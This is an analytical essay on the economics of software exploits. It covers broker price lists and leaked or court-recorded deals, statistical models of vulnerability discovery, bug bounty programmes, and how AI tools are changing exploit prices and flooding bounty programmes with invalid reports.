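| True mean time | Share who succeed | Average time of those who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 10 hours | 55% | 3.5 hours |
| 40 hours | 18% | 3.9 hours |
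| 400 hours | 2% | 4.0 hours |

The last two tasks look almost equally hard, although one takes ten times as long as the other. Dividing everyone's hours, including those of people who failed, by the number of successes recovers the true mean time. If that mean is ten hours, 100 people would spend about 551 hours in total and succeed about 55 times. But this correction assumes that the hazard rate stays constant even for people who gave up because they had run out of ideas.

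### Volunteers and small targets

Recruited attackers have different incentives from criminals. The most active students in the Chalmers pilot said the prize made little difference and that they attacked mainly out of interest. They had no reason to fear arrest, and the rules forbade them to damage anything. A thief might work much longer for money, or more slowly to avoid detection.

The targets also have to be small enough for somebody to break in the time available. Few volunteers would stay for an attack as long as Roche's EUCLEAK, which took two years.

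## What exploit brokers offer to pay

Exploit brokers offer professionals millions of dollars for a way to break into an iPhone, which few volunteers would spend months trying to find. Some brokers publish the most they will pay for each kind of target. If they offer more for one phone's exploits than for another's, the first phone may be harder to break into.

Brokers offer the most for full chains, which are series of exploits that together give an attacker control of the whole phone, starting from a message or web page. Typically, one exploit runs the attacker's code inside an app, a second escapes the sandbox that confines the app, and a third gains the privileges of the operating system. A zero-click chain works without any action by the victim, while a one-click chain needs the victim to do something such as open a link. A chain with persistence keeps working after the phone restarts.

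### How a purchase works

The most detailed public record of exploit purchases comes from Hacking Team, an Italian maker of surveillance software whose emails leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* (2015) uses the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with brokers and freelance researchers.

A buyer wants proof that an exploit works, but a seller who hands it over for testing cannot take it back. The two sides therefore agree on the requirements first, and the buyer pays after a test. Hacking Team had three days to test the first exploit it bought from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, who trusted the company to test it without him. Buyers can be careless about the requirements. Hacking Team paid the American broker Netragard $80,500 for an exploit of Adobe Reader, down from an asking price of $100,000. During testing it found that the exploit failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1,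 which was not in the specification. The developer offered to add that version for another $30,000.

An exploit loses much of its value once the vendor patches the flaw, so buyers hold back part of the payment. Netragard's contract split the price of exploits above $40,000 into installments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and reduced the total if a patch came out before the last installment. Adobe patched the flaw behind Toropov's third exploit within a month of the sale, and he supplied a free replacement.

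When a broker pays in stages, the seller's expected income depends on how quickly others discover the flaw. Suppose a seller agrees to $1 million, with half on acceptance and the rest in four equal monthly payments that stop if the maker repairs the flaw. With a 10% chance of repair each month, the seller will receive about $887,000 on average. With a 30% chance, the average falls to about $722,000, even though the exploit took the same work to build.

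Exclusivity also raises the price. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exploit if he promised not to sell it to anyone else. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for shared use. A buyer cannot easily check such a promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* points out that the broker may resell the exploit, or the developer may offer it to several brokers. Buyers who suspect this have a reason to use an exploit quickly, before it stops working.

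### Posted maximums since 2015

Chaouki Bekrar founded Zerodium in 2015 and published its price list that November, breaking what he called the first rule of the business. Crowdfense, a Dubai broker, and Operation Zero, a Russian one, later published their own. These are the most that each broker offered for a full chain:

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 |
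| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |

Zerodium's September 2019 prices come from Paganini's *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive in the new Zerodium price* (2019), and Crowdfense's 2026 prices come from ForkLog. The other prices come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that relied on AI research tools and contains some errors. Accounts of Zerodium's 2015 price list differ, and Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* puts the iPhone maximum at only $150,000.

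Zerodium raised its maximum offer for an iPhone exploit to $1.5 million in 2016 and $2 million in January 2019. Crowdfense's highest offer in 2024 was $9 million, for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. According to the compilation, Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, had reduced its $20 million offer to $2.5 million by August 2025.

*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) analysed such lists and, according to the compilation, found that prices rose by about 44% a year. But a combined series can rise because a new broker enters with higher prices, even if no broker has raised an offer. Crowdfense's own maximum offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or about 18% a year.

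A broker's advertised maximum applies only to the best exploit a researcher could submit. When Zerodium raised its Android offer in 2019, Paganini quoted a company statement that its payments ranged from $2,000 to $2 million, depending on the target's popularity and security, the exploit's reliability, and the number of versions it worked on. In Tech Monitor (2022), the researcher Max Smeets warns that price lists do not show what brokers pay, since a broker can spread payments over time and cancel them. According to the compilation, Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that deals usually close at 30 to 70% of the advertised maximum.

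A posted price therefore provides neither of Schechter's bounds on the cost to break, since an unclaimed reward gives the lower bound and a completed sale gives the upper. Brokers don't announce which offers researchers have accepted, so an outsider cannot tell whether the cost is above or below a $2 million offer. Even an offer known to be unclaimed is weak evidence of a higher cost if capable researchers refuse to sell to brokers.

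### Prices in leaks and court records

Some actual deals are public:

| Year | Exploit | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux, to a US agency | $50,000 | seller's own account |
| 2013 | Adobe Flash, non-exclusive | $45,000 | leaked emails |
| 2014 | Adobe Reader | $80,500 | leaked emails |
| 2016 | a locked iPhone 5C, for the FBI | $900,000 | newspaper report |
| 2022 | component stolen from a US contractor | about $240,000 | court records |
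| 2023 | another from the same contractor | $2 million | court records |
| 2025 | another from the same contractor | $500,000 | court records |

The last three are contract prices, and the seller may not have received all of the money. The seller, Peter Williams, was an executive at Trenchant, which builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He copied eight exploit components from his employer's secure network and sold them to Operation Zero. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes contracts much like Hacking Team's. Operation Zero paid once it had confirmed that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. The 2025 contract set an initial payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. In another contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of technical support for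 $10,000 a month.

According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million, or about a third. The compilation divides the $1.3 million by eight, giving about $162,000 per exploit, and compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer. The comparison is misleading because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, while Williams sold components and did not collect all his instalments. The court records also contain evidence that posted prices can be genuine, since the $2 million contract of December 2023 was consistent with an offer Operation Zero had advertised that September.

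These prices have little to do with the effort of finding the flaws, because Williams stole his employer's work. He told the FBI that two of the tools alone had cost Trenchant about $35 million. The court ordered him to pay much less, $11.3 million in total restitution, as Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The prices also can't be matched to a platform, because the public records do not identify the products. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* infers that the tools probably targeted phones or browsers, because prosecutors said they could give access to millions of devices.

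Known deals are also an unusual sample. They became public because somebody stole a company's emails, a seller talked or the police made an arrest. Deals that stayed secret may have had quite different prices.

### The 2019 reversal

The best evidence that prices follow security comes from September 2019, when Zerodium first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits. It also cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar said that Google and Samsung had made Android so secure that full chains had become "very hard and time consuming" to develop. 9to5Mac's *Exploit market ‘flooded’ with iOS vulnerabilities, driving down their value* reports that he was also receiving so many iPhone exploits that he had begun to refuse some. In May 2020 the company temporarily stopped buying iPhone exploits because it had too many submissions, according to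 MacRumors' *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020).

A sound economic argument supports this explanation. If many researchers can build a chain for $300,000 and a broker offers $2 million, more of them will build one, until the broker has enough chains and lowers the offer. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of the work.

But Bekrar also said the flood was mainly due to many researchers switching to full-time work on the iPhone. More people looking for flaws can lower the price even if the phone is as secure as before. Bekrar also stood to gain from saying the market was flooded, since researchers who believe it will accept less. He said the flood consisted mostly of Safari and iMessage chains, yet in the same announcement Zerodium raised its offer for zero-click iMessage exploits by 50%, to $1.5 million. The two are compatible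 if most of the iMessage chains he was turning away needed a click or were unreliable.

Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, agreed that iPhone chains were more common, but said that not all of them were "intelligence-grade". Zapparoli Manzoni attributed the difficulty of Android instead to the many manufacturers that modify it, which makes a chain that works on all Android phones almost impossible to find. If so, much of the price of a universal chain pays for coverage of many models. A spy targeting one Android phone does not need that coverage, so the price may greatly overstate the cost of breaking into that phone.

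The Hacker News, a security news site, said Android was probably not getting harder to hack remotely and suggested that demand had risen instead. The brokers' price lists rank Android and the iPhone differently. In 2019 Zerodium offered 25% more for Android than for the iPhone, while Crowdfense offered the same for both. By 2024 Crowdfense was offering more for the iPhone.

### Two equally secure phones with different prices

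Brokers can offer more than three times as much for an exploit chain against one phone as for a chain against another that is equally hard to break into, because more customers want the first. Suppose a chain for either phone takes $500,000 of work. Ten government agencies want to spy on users of the first phone and three on users of the second, and each will pay $400,000 for shared use of a chain. A broker can resell the first chain for a total of $4 million and the second for $1.2 million. After keeping 15%, the broker can offer researchers up to $3.4 million for the first and $1.02 million for the second.

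Over time, competition among researchers could bring both prices down towards $500,000. But if only a handful of people can do the work, they can hold out for most of what buyers will pay. Researchers will not keep selling for less than the work costs them, so the price should lie between that cost and the most buyers will pay, but a price list alone does not show where.

Offers for the same exploit can differ even though the effort to find it was the same. According to the compilation, one US agency offered Charlie Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit he sold in 2007. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

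Demand from buyers in one country can also raise the price of an exploit without its target becoming more secure. In September 2021 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered 20% more than Zerodium for a Chrome chain, a premium that grugq considers fairly normal in *Russian 0day thirst traps*. For the messaging app Signal, it later offered three times the usual price, or a million dollars extra. grugq, who has brokered exploits himself, attributes the higher offer to the war in Ukraine, where almost 80% of phones run Android and Signal has more than two million daily users.

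grugq also considers whether legal risk explains the premium. Western researchers who sell to a Russian broker may go to prison, and will want extra money for the risk. If a researcher sees a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $10 million, the extra has to be at least $500,000, whatever the target. He rejects this explanation for Signal because the premium was too large and did not apply to other apps. According to Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*, criminal sellers' prices also depend on their reputation, the number of buyers and how widely people use the target.

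Buyers do not value difficulty in itself. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* says these customers want a steady supply of "good, simple, dumb, reliable bugs". What counts as good depends on the customer. Lawfare contrasts the US National Security Agency, which needs lasting access to its targets and so is careful not to expose its exploits, with agencies that have more short-term aims. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, argues that US buyers favour expensive exploits because they demand accuracy, stealth and trusted suppliers. Two governments with different standards could therefore pay very different amounts for access to the same phone.

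Low prices are just as hard to interpret. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* looked at archived prices from Nvwa, a Chinese buying programme that no longer operates publicly, and found that flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet, were much cheaper than flaws in computers and phones. Edge devices may be easier to break into, but their flaws may also sell for less because each model has fewer users than Windows or the iPhone.

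Brokers may also post high prices for publicity. An offer of $20 million gets a little-known broker into the news and costs nothing unless the broker accepts an exploit at that price. Makers' rewards for reporting flaws can also influence brokers' offers, since a researcher can report a flaw to the maker instead of selling it to a broker.

### Brokers after the 2026 sanctions

Of the three brokers, only Crowdfense has offers that are still current in 2026. According to ForkLog, Zerodium had become less competitive by the mid-2020s because newer brokers had more money and faster software updates from Apple and Google shortened the life of exploits. It is unclear whether Zerodium still buys exploits.

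The US government sanctioned Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and several associates on 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced to seven years and three months. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) identifies this as the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions make it riskier for Western researchers to sell to Operation Zero and harder for the company to pay them. They do much less to deter Russian researchers and Russian government customers.

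After the earlier Hacking Team leak, Netragard's owner said that he had shut down the firm's exploit-buying programme, but he later restarted it. Williams was not deterred by the FBI's investigation of the thefts, which he already knew about when he signed his $500,000 contract in June 2025. Since brokers do not publish their sales, nobody outside the trade can tell whether the case has made exploits more expensive.

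### Whether AI makes exploits cheaper

AI has reduced the cost of finding many kinds of flaw, and two people who sell security work disagree about how this affects the price of a full exploit chain. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the best exploits are becoming more valuable. Researchers who give the same public AI model the same simple instructions tend to find the same flaws, so those flaws soon become worthless. An exploit that only one party knows about is scarcer and commands a higher price. As evidence, Vlcek cites maximum offers of $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 to $9 million today.

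Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI tools for finding flaws that others miss, so the argument also promotes its products. The figures are offers posted by different brokers, and the recent ones were already on Crowdfense's list in 2024, so they cannot show how the much stronger AI models of 2026 have affected prices. Crowdfense's maximum offer for an iPhone exploit chain was the same in 2026 as in 2024. AI may have had no effect, opposite effects may have cancelled out, or Crowdfense may not have revised its list.

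d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, expects a more volatile market. Her firm, Margin Research, works in offensive security and so has its own interest in how customers value exploits. She uses the term "half-day" for an exploit that is still unknown to the software's maker but targets a product that AI models are searching intensively. Somebody else may find the flaw at any time, so buyers have to assume that the exploit will have a short life. She argues that half-days are still worth buying, but that the supply could swing quickly between too many and too few.

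Separating the price of an exploit from the price of access makes the two views easier to compare. Suppose an agency values access to a certain phone at $200,000 a month. An exploit that lasts a year is worth $2.4 million to it. If AI helps the phone's maker find flaws sooner and exploits last only three months, each is worth $600,000, a fall of 75%. But the agency now needs four a year, so continuous access can still cost $2.4 million a year. The price per exploit fell because the maker repaired flaws faster, but someone who looked only at that price would conclude that the phone had become much easier to break into.

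Future prices depend on whether AI shortens the life of exploits faster than it reduces the cost of building new ones. If researchers cannot build four chains a year, agencies will compete for the few available, and the price of a month's access will rise, as Vlcek's argument implies. If AI lets many researchers build chains in days, the price will fall. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. It reports that the security company XBOW used AI to build a working three-flaw Chrome chain in six days. Google has since repaired all three flaws.

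Prices on criminal forums are weak evidence because the advertised exploits may not work. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a seller advertised an exploit chain for current iPhones at $17,000 for exclusive use. Crowdfense's maximum is about 400 times as much. A seller with a working chain would have had a strong reason to approach a broker instead, so the low price is a reason to doubt the exploit rather than the iPhone's security. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied forum advertisements from January to October 2026 and found that some deals closed in under six hours, but its researchers offered no independent confirmation that the advertised exploits worked, according to Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026).

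## Bug bounties and vulnerability discovery rates

Exploit brokers keep their purchases secret, but software makers usually publish flaws after fixing them, and many also reveal what they paid the people who reported them. An unclaimed bug bounty may mean that finding a flaw costs more than the reward, as in Schechter's proposed market. A falling rate of reported flaws may mean that a program is running out of flaws that are cheap to find.

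Inferring a program's security from its vulnerability reports requires knowing how hard people were looking, which the records don't include. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, the library's developers tripled the pace of their work and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. Anyone who judged OpenSSL by the number of reports would have concluded that it was becoming less secure while its developers were fixing it.

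### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for a decline in ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. He used the Goel–Okumoto model from reliability engineering. It assumes that a release ships with N flaws and that each undiscovered flaw has the same constant chance b of discovery per unit of time, so people find flaws at the rate

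Nb × e^(−bt)

With 100 flaws and b = 0.25 a year, the rate starts at 25 flaws a year and drops to about 12 after three years. Rescorla fitted this curve to four operating-system releases. Converted into half-lives, the results were:

| Release | Known flaws | Best-fitting half-life | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | no fit possible | – |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | 8.4 years | 0.17 |
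| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | 2.1 years | 0.29 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | 1.7 years | 0.33 |

None of these declines is statistically significant, so Rescorla could not exclude a constant rate. If the rate is constant, the supply of flaws is practically endless, and repairing one does little to delay the next attacker. But he could not exclude rapid depletion either. The best estimate for Red Hat is that the flaws halve every 20 months, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate.

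Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, and found a clear decline in the discovery rate only for flaws from 1999. Pooling all 1,391 flaws gave a half-life of about 2.8 years, but pooling exaggerates depletion because a program released in 2001 cannot have had any five-year-old flaws by 2003.

He drew an unwelcome conclusion about publishing flaws. Publication leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the repair, at a total cost of C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there is a chance p that criminals will find the flaw later, use it privately at a cost of C_priv, and then cause the public damage as well. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

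p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do half as much damage as public ones, the probability p that an attacker would rediscover a vulnerability has to exceed two thirds for disclosing it to reduce total damage. Rescorla doubted that rediscovery was anywhere near that common.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found that reports of older flaws declined over time in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. The ICAT vulnerability database often listed only recent versions as affected, which made old flaws look new, so they dated each flaw from the source code's history. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the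 end of the sixth year.

They tried seven reliability models, and only one, Musa's logarithmic model, both fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. It put the discovery rate at 0.051 flaws a day at the start and 0.024 at the end, or one every 20 days and then one every 42. In the model's standard form, those two figures give a rate after t years of

0.051/(1 + 0.15t)

This curve flattens much sooner than Rescorla's exponential. The discovery rate roughly halved in seven and a half years, but the next halving would take about another 14 years. Ozment and Schechter's software estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws. That percentage is a doubtful guide to how many remain, because under the standard model the total number of discoveries grows without limit.

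The two studies are compatible, because OpenBSD's record was longer and more accurately dated, and its developers were unusually keen to remove flaws. But neither study could measure the effort spent searching for vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. If only half as many people had been looking in the second half of the period, reports would have fallen from 58 to about 29 without any depletion of the remaining vulnerabilities.

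Effort and discoveries seem to be correlated. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and 21 for the web server software Tomcat, and found that the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. They found that the number of flaws per million lines of code fell over time in both, although new code was not consistently better than old. Part of this fall is an artefact of slow discovery, because half of the OpenBSD flaws took more than 477 days to come to light and people have had less time to find flaws in the newest releases. The researchers acknowledge this. They also report nearly ten times as many flaws in Firefox as in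 OpenBSD, relative to code size, but Firefox has a large developer community and pays for reports, so more people may have been looking.

### A private stock of 207 exploits

Published records leave out the flaws that their finders keep secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses data on 207 exploits that a private research group built between 2002 and 2016, many of them for governments. Analysts at RAND, the American research organisation where both worked, spent 30 to 45 minutes on each exploit, searching public sources to see whether anyone else had found and published the flaw it used.

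For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the average time from discovery to publication was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate the average with an exponential distribution. The fit is reasonable, since an exponential distribution with that average has a median of 4.8 years, and the median estimated from the data was 5.1.

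They also calculated that outsiders find and publish about 5.8% of a stock of exploits each year. That rate implies an average life of about 17 years, but the estimated average was 6.9 years, which implies that 13.5% become public each year. The gap may arise because the 5.8% is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, and because the stock includes exploits of unknown status that the lifetime estimate left out.

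The same data include a rare measurement of effort. After finding a suitable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to turn it into a reliable exploit, with a range of one to 955 days. These figures exclude the time spent finding the flaw, and people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that this usually takes longer. They include periods when a developer had put an exploit aside.

Neither lifetimes nor rediscovery rates translate directly into costs. In a later report, RAND found that flaws in companies' computing infrastructure lasted an average of 1,115 days, longer than those in other software, and inferred that exploits for that infrastructure cost less to develop. A longer-lasting flaw lets a buyer spread the cost of an exploit over more days of use. But flaws can last because they are difficult to find, which would make each exploit more expensive.

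Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also objects that RAND's figures cover only flaws that became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about foreign spies, who do not publish the flaws they find. RAND's data come from one small collection that may not be typical.

### How many flaws remain

If two people search the same program independently and keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few to find. Ecologists use this reasoning to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

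N = n₁n₂/m

If one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 200. Together they have found 80, so about 120 remain undiscovered. With only two in common, the estimated total rises to 1,000.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 80 very hard ones, and both teams find exactly the 20 easy ones. The formula then gives a total of 20 instead of 100. It overestimates the total when the teams search in different ways. If one team uses automated tests and the other reads the code, they may find no flaws in common even in a program with few flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, repairing one barely affects an attacker's costs, because another is available. If they are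 very hard to find, repairing one may affect those costs a great deal.

Duplicate discoveries are more common among people who report flaws to software makers. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version gave higher figures for the browsers, partly because it counted repeated reports from the same person and duplicates from Google's own testing system.

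The difference from RAND's 5.8% is larger than it looks, because a flaw in a secret stockpile can be rediscovered years later, but nobody has a reason to report a flaw again once the vendor fixes it. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Bounty hunters may therefore be concentrating on the same easy flaws, or reacting to the same news and techniques. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

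### Ten more flaws for a thousand times the machines

Automated testing makes it easier to study how the number of discoveries depends on effort, because researchers can count machine-hours. In fuzzing, a program feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but that finding linearly more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

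The mechanism is that some flaws are much rarer targets than others. Suppose that one machine needs an average of one day to hit the easiest flaw in a program, two days to hit the next, four for the one after that, and so on, with each flaw twice as hard to hit as the last. If every input is an independent random try, the average results of a 24-hour test are:

| Machines | Flaws found in a day |
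|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.3 |
| 1,024 | 11.3 |

Beyond the first few machines, each doubling of the number of machines adds about one flaw. Finding the last seven flaws took 1,016 extra machines. By contrast, eight machines can do in three hours what one machine does in a day.

The same arithmetic shows how a reward affects the search. Suppose a machine costs $10 a day and each new flaw earns $5,000. Going from 256 machines to 512 costs another $2,560 and finds about one more flaw, so it is worth doing. Doubling again costs another $5,120, which is more than the reward. Raising the reward to $10,000 would make the second doubling worthwhile, but that doubling would find only about one more flaw.

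The number of flaws found in this example grows with the logarithm of the effort, as it does in Musa's model. The discovery rate drops steeply at first and then becomes almost flat, so someone who starts recording several years after a program's release could easily mistake it for a constant rate.

The result applies to one fuzzer used in one way. A better fuzzer, or a person who understands the code, may easily find a flaw that random inputs would take centuries to hit.

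### What a paid reward measures

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared about three years of bounties for two browsers:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of repaired flaws that came through the bounty | 28% | 24% |

The Chrome and Firefox programmes spent almost the same amount on rewards, but Chrome received more than twice as many paid reports. The average reward per report is not a reliable measure of how much it cost to find flaws in each browser, because the programmes had different payment schemes and different rules about which flaws deserved a reward. Firefox paid a flat $3,000, while Chrome mostly paid small sums and occasionally a very large one, which may have attracted more people.

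The average reward is also a poor measure of the effort behind a report. It leaves out the hours of people who found nothing or who found a flaw second. If ten people each do $1,000 of work and one of them collects $3,000, the search cost $10,000. Only about a quarter of the repaired flaws earned rewards, since the makers' own staff and others found the rest.

Finifter and colleagues judged both programmes good value compared with hiring security researchers. Cheap discoveries are partly a sign of an efficient programme, but they also mean that the flaws were cheap for attackers to find.

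A fall in reports may also mean that researchers have moved to newer programmes, not that few flaws remain. Maillart and colleagues, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same product falls faster than rewards rise. Suppose the first flaw pays $500 and a week's work has a 50% chance of finding it. For each later flaw, the chance halves and the reward rises by half. The expected weekly income falls from $250 to $188 and then $141. A new programme, where nobody has found the easy flaws yet, offers an expected $250 again, so the researcher moves there.

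When researchers move from an old bug bounty programme to a new one, reports fall in the old programme and surge in the new one. The new product may be at least as secure as the old one was at launch. The old product has improved because its easiest flaws are gone, but many researchers have also stopped searching it, so the fall in reports exaggerates the improvement.

### What Apple and Google offer

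The largest rewards are for attacks like those that brokers buy. These are the amounts that the companies set in their announcements of 2019 (Android), 2024 (Chrome) and 2025 (Apple):

| Product | Maximum | What the researcher must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million | a remote takeover that needs no action by the victim |
| iPhone | $1 million | a remote takeover that needs one click, or an attack by radio from nearby |
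| iPhone | $500,000 | a break-in to a locked phone in the attacker's hands |
| Android | $1 million | a remote takeover of a Pixel phone that survives a restart and compromises its Titan M security chip |
| Chrome | $250,000 | code that runs outside the browser's sandbox |

Apple also pays bonuses for attacks that defeat Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of surveillance, or that work on test versions of its software. These bonuses can bring a reward above $5 million. Typical payments are far smaller. When it announced the new rewards, Apple said it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each.

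Readers cannot use the table to rank the products by security, because the rewards are for different tasks. Google's $1 million is for defeating a separate security chip, which Apple's categories do not mention. Apple doubled its reward for a zero-click iPhone exploit chain in 2025, from $1 million to $2 million, but it chose the timing and the amount, so the increase does not mean that the phone became twice as hard to break into.

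Crowdfense pays up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, while Apple's reward is $2 million before bonuses. Crowdfense's customers want to use the chain in secret for as long as it works, whereas Apple wants to end its use. A researcher who reports to Apple earns less but can take public credit, avoids the legal risks of the trade, and knows that the work will not help anyone spy on people. Apple's offer is better for a researcher who values these benefits at more than $5 million.

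### Why an unclaimed reward is weak evidence

Suppose a company offers $100,000 for a certain kind of attack, and a year passes without a claim. As with Bramah's padlock, this means little unless capable people tried. Say there was initially a 50% chance that the product had a flaw that somebody could find for less than $100,000, and that each serious searcher would have a 20% chance of finding it. The probability that such a flaw exists then depends on how many people searched in vain:

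| Serious searchers | Chance that a flaw cheaper than the reward remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |

If nobody searched for vulnerabilities, a year without a claim gives the company no new evidence about its security. A company that knows only that nobody claimed the reward cannot tell how many people searched, so it doesn't know which row of the table applies. Even 20 searchers provide less evidence than the table implies if they all use the same tools and read the same papers, as the 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK showed.

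Programmes could make their rewards more informative by recording searches that fail. A company could pay selected researchers by the hour and publish the hours, or at least report how many people registered and how long they spent on the product. But volunteers have little reason to document a fruitless month when a bounty pays only for flaws.

An unclaimed reward also suggests that an attack costs more than the reward only if the reward is the finder's best offer. If a broker would pay $5 million for an iPhone exploit chain, a researcher could develop one with $500,000 of work and sell it to the broker, leaving Apple's $2 million reward unclaimed.

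### Bounties in a flood of automated reports

AI has made it so easy to search for vulnerabilities that some bounty programmes can no longer keep up with the reports they receive. Google's bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

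*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that Google warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others identified real mistakes in code that never runs. Google first demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in its less important projects. Seven months later it closed that part of the programme altogether.

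The freeze is partial. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems it uses to build and distribute the software), and a separate bounty covers some flaws that affect its cloud products. Researchers can also earn money by improving the security of Google's open-source projects.

The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. The developers continued to accept reports but removed the financial incentive to send bad ones.

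The cost of running a bounty rises quickly as the share of valid reports falls. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each report, each valid report costs about $1,300 in review time when 15% of reports are valid and $4,000 when 5% are. Producing an automated report may cost the sender a few cents. Ozment worried that a bug auction would attract too few testers. These programmes attracted many submissions, but most came from people who had not checked whether the flaw was real.

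Valid reports can also overwhelm a software maker. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says Google is "completely overwhelmed" by the number of flaws that AI models are finding, both inside and outside the company, and that this is affecting how it handles Android fixes. Keverenge adds that one of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications.

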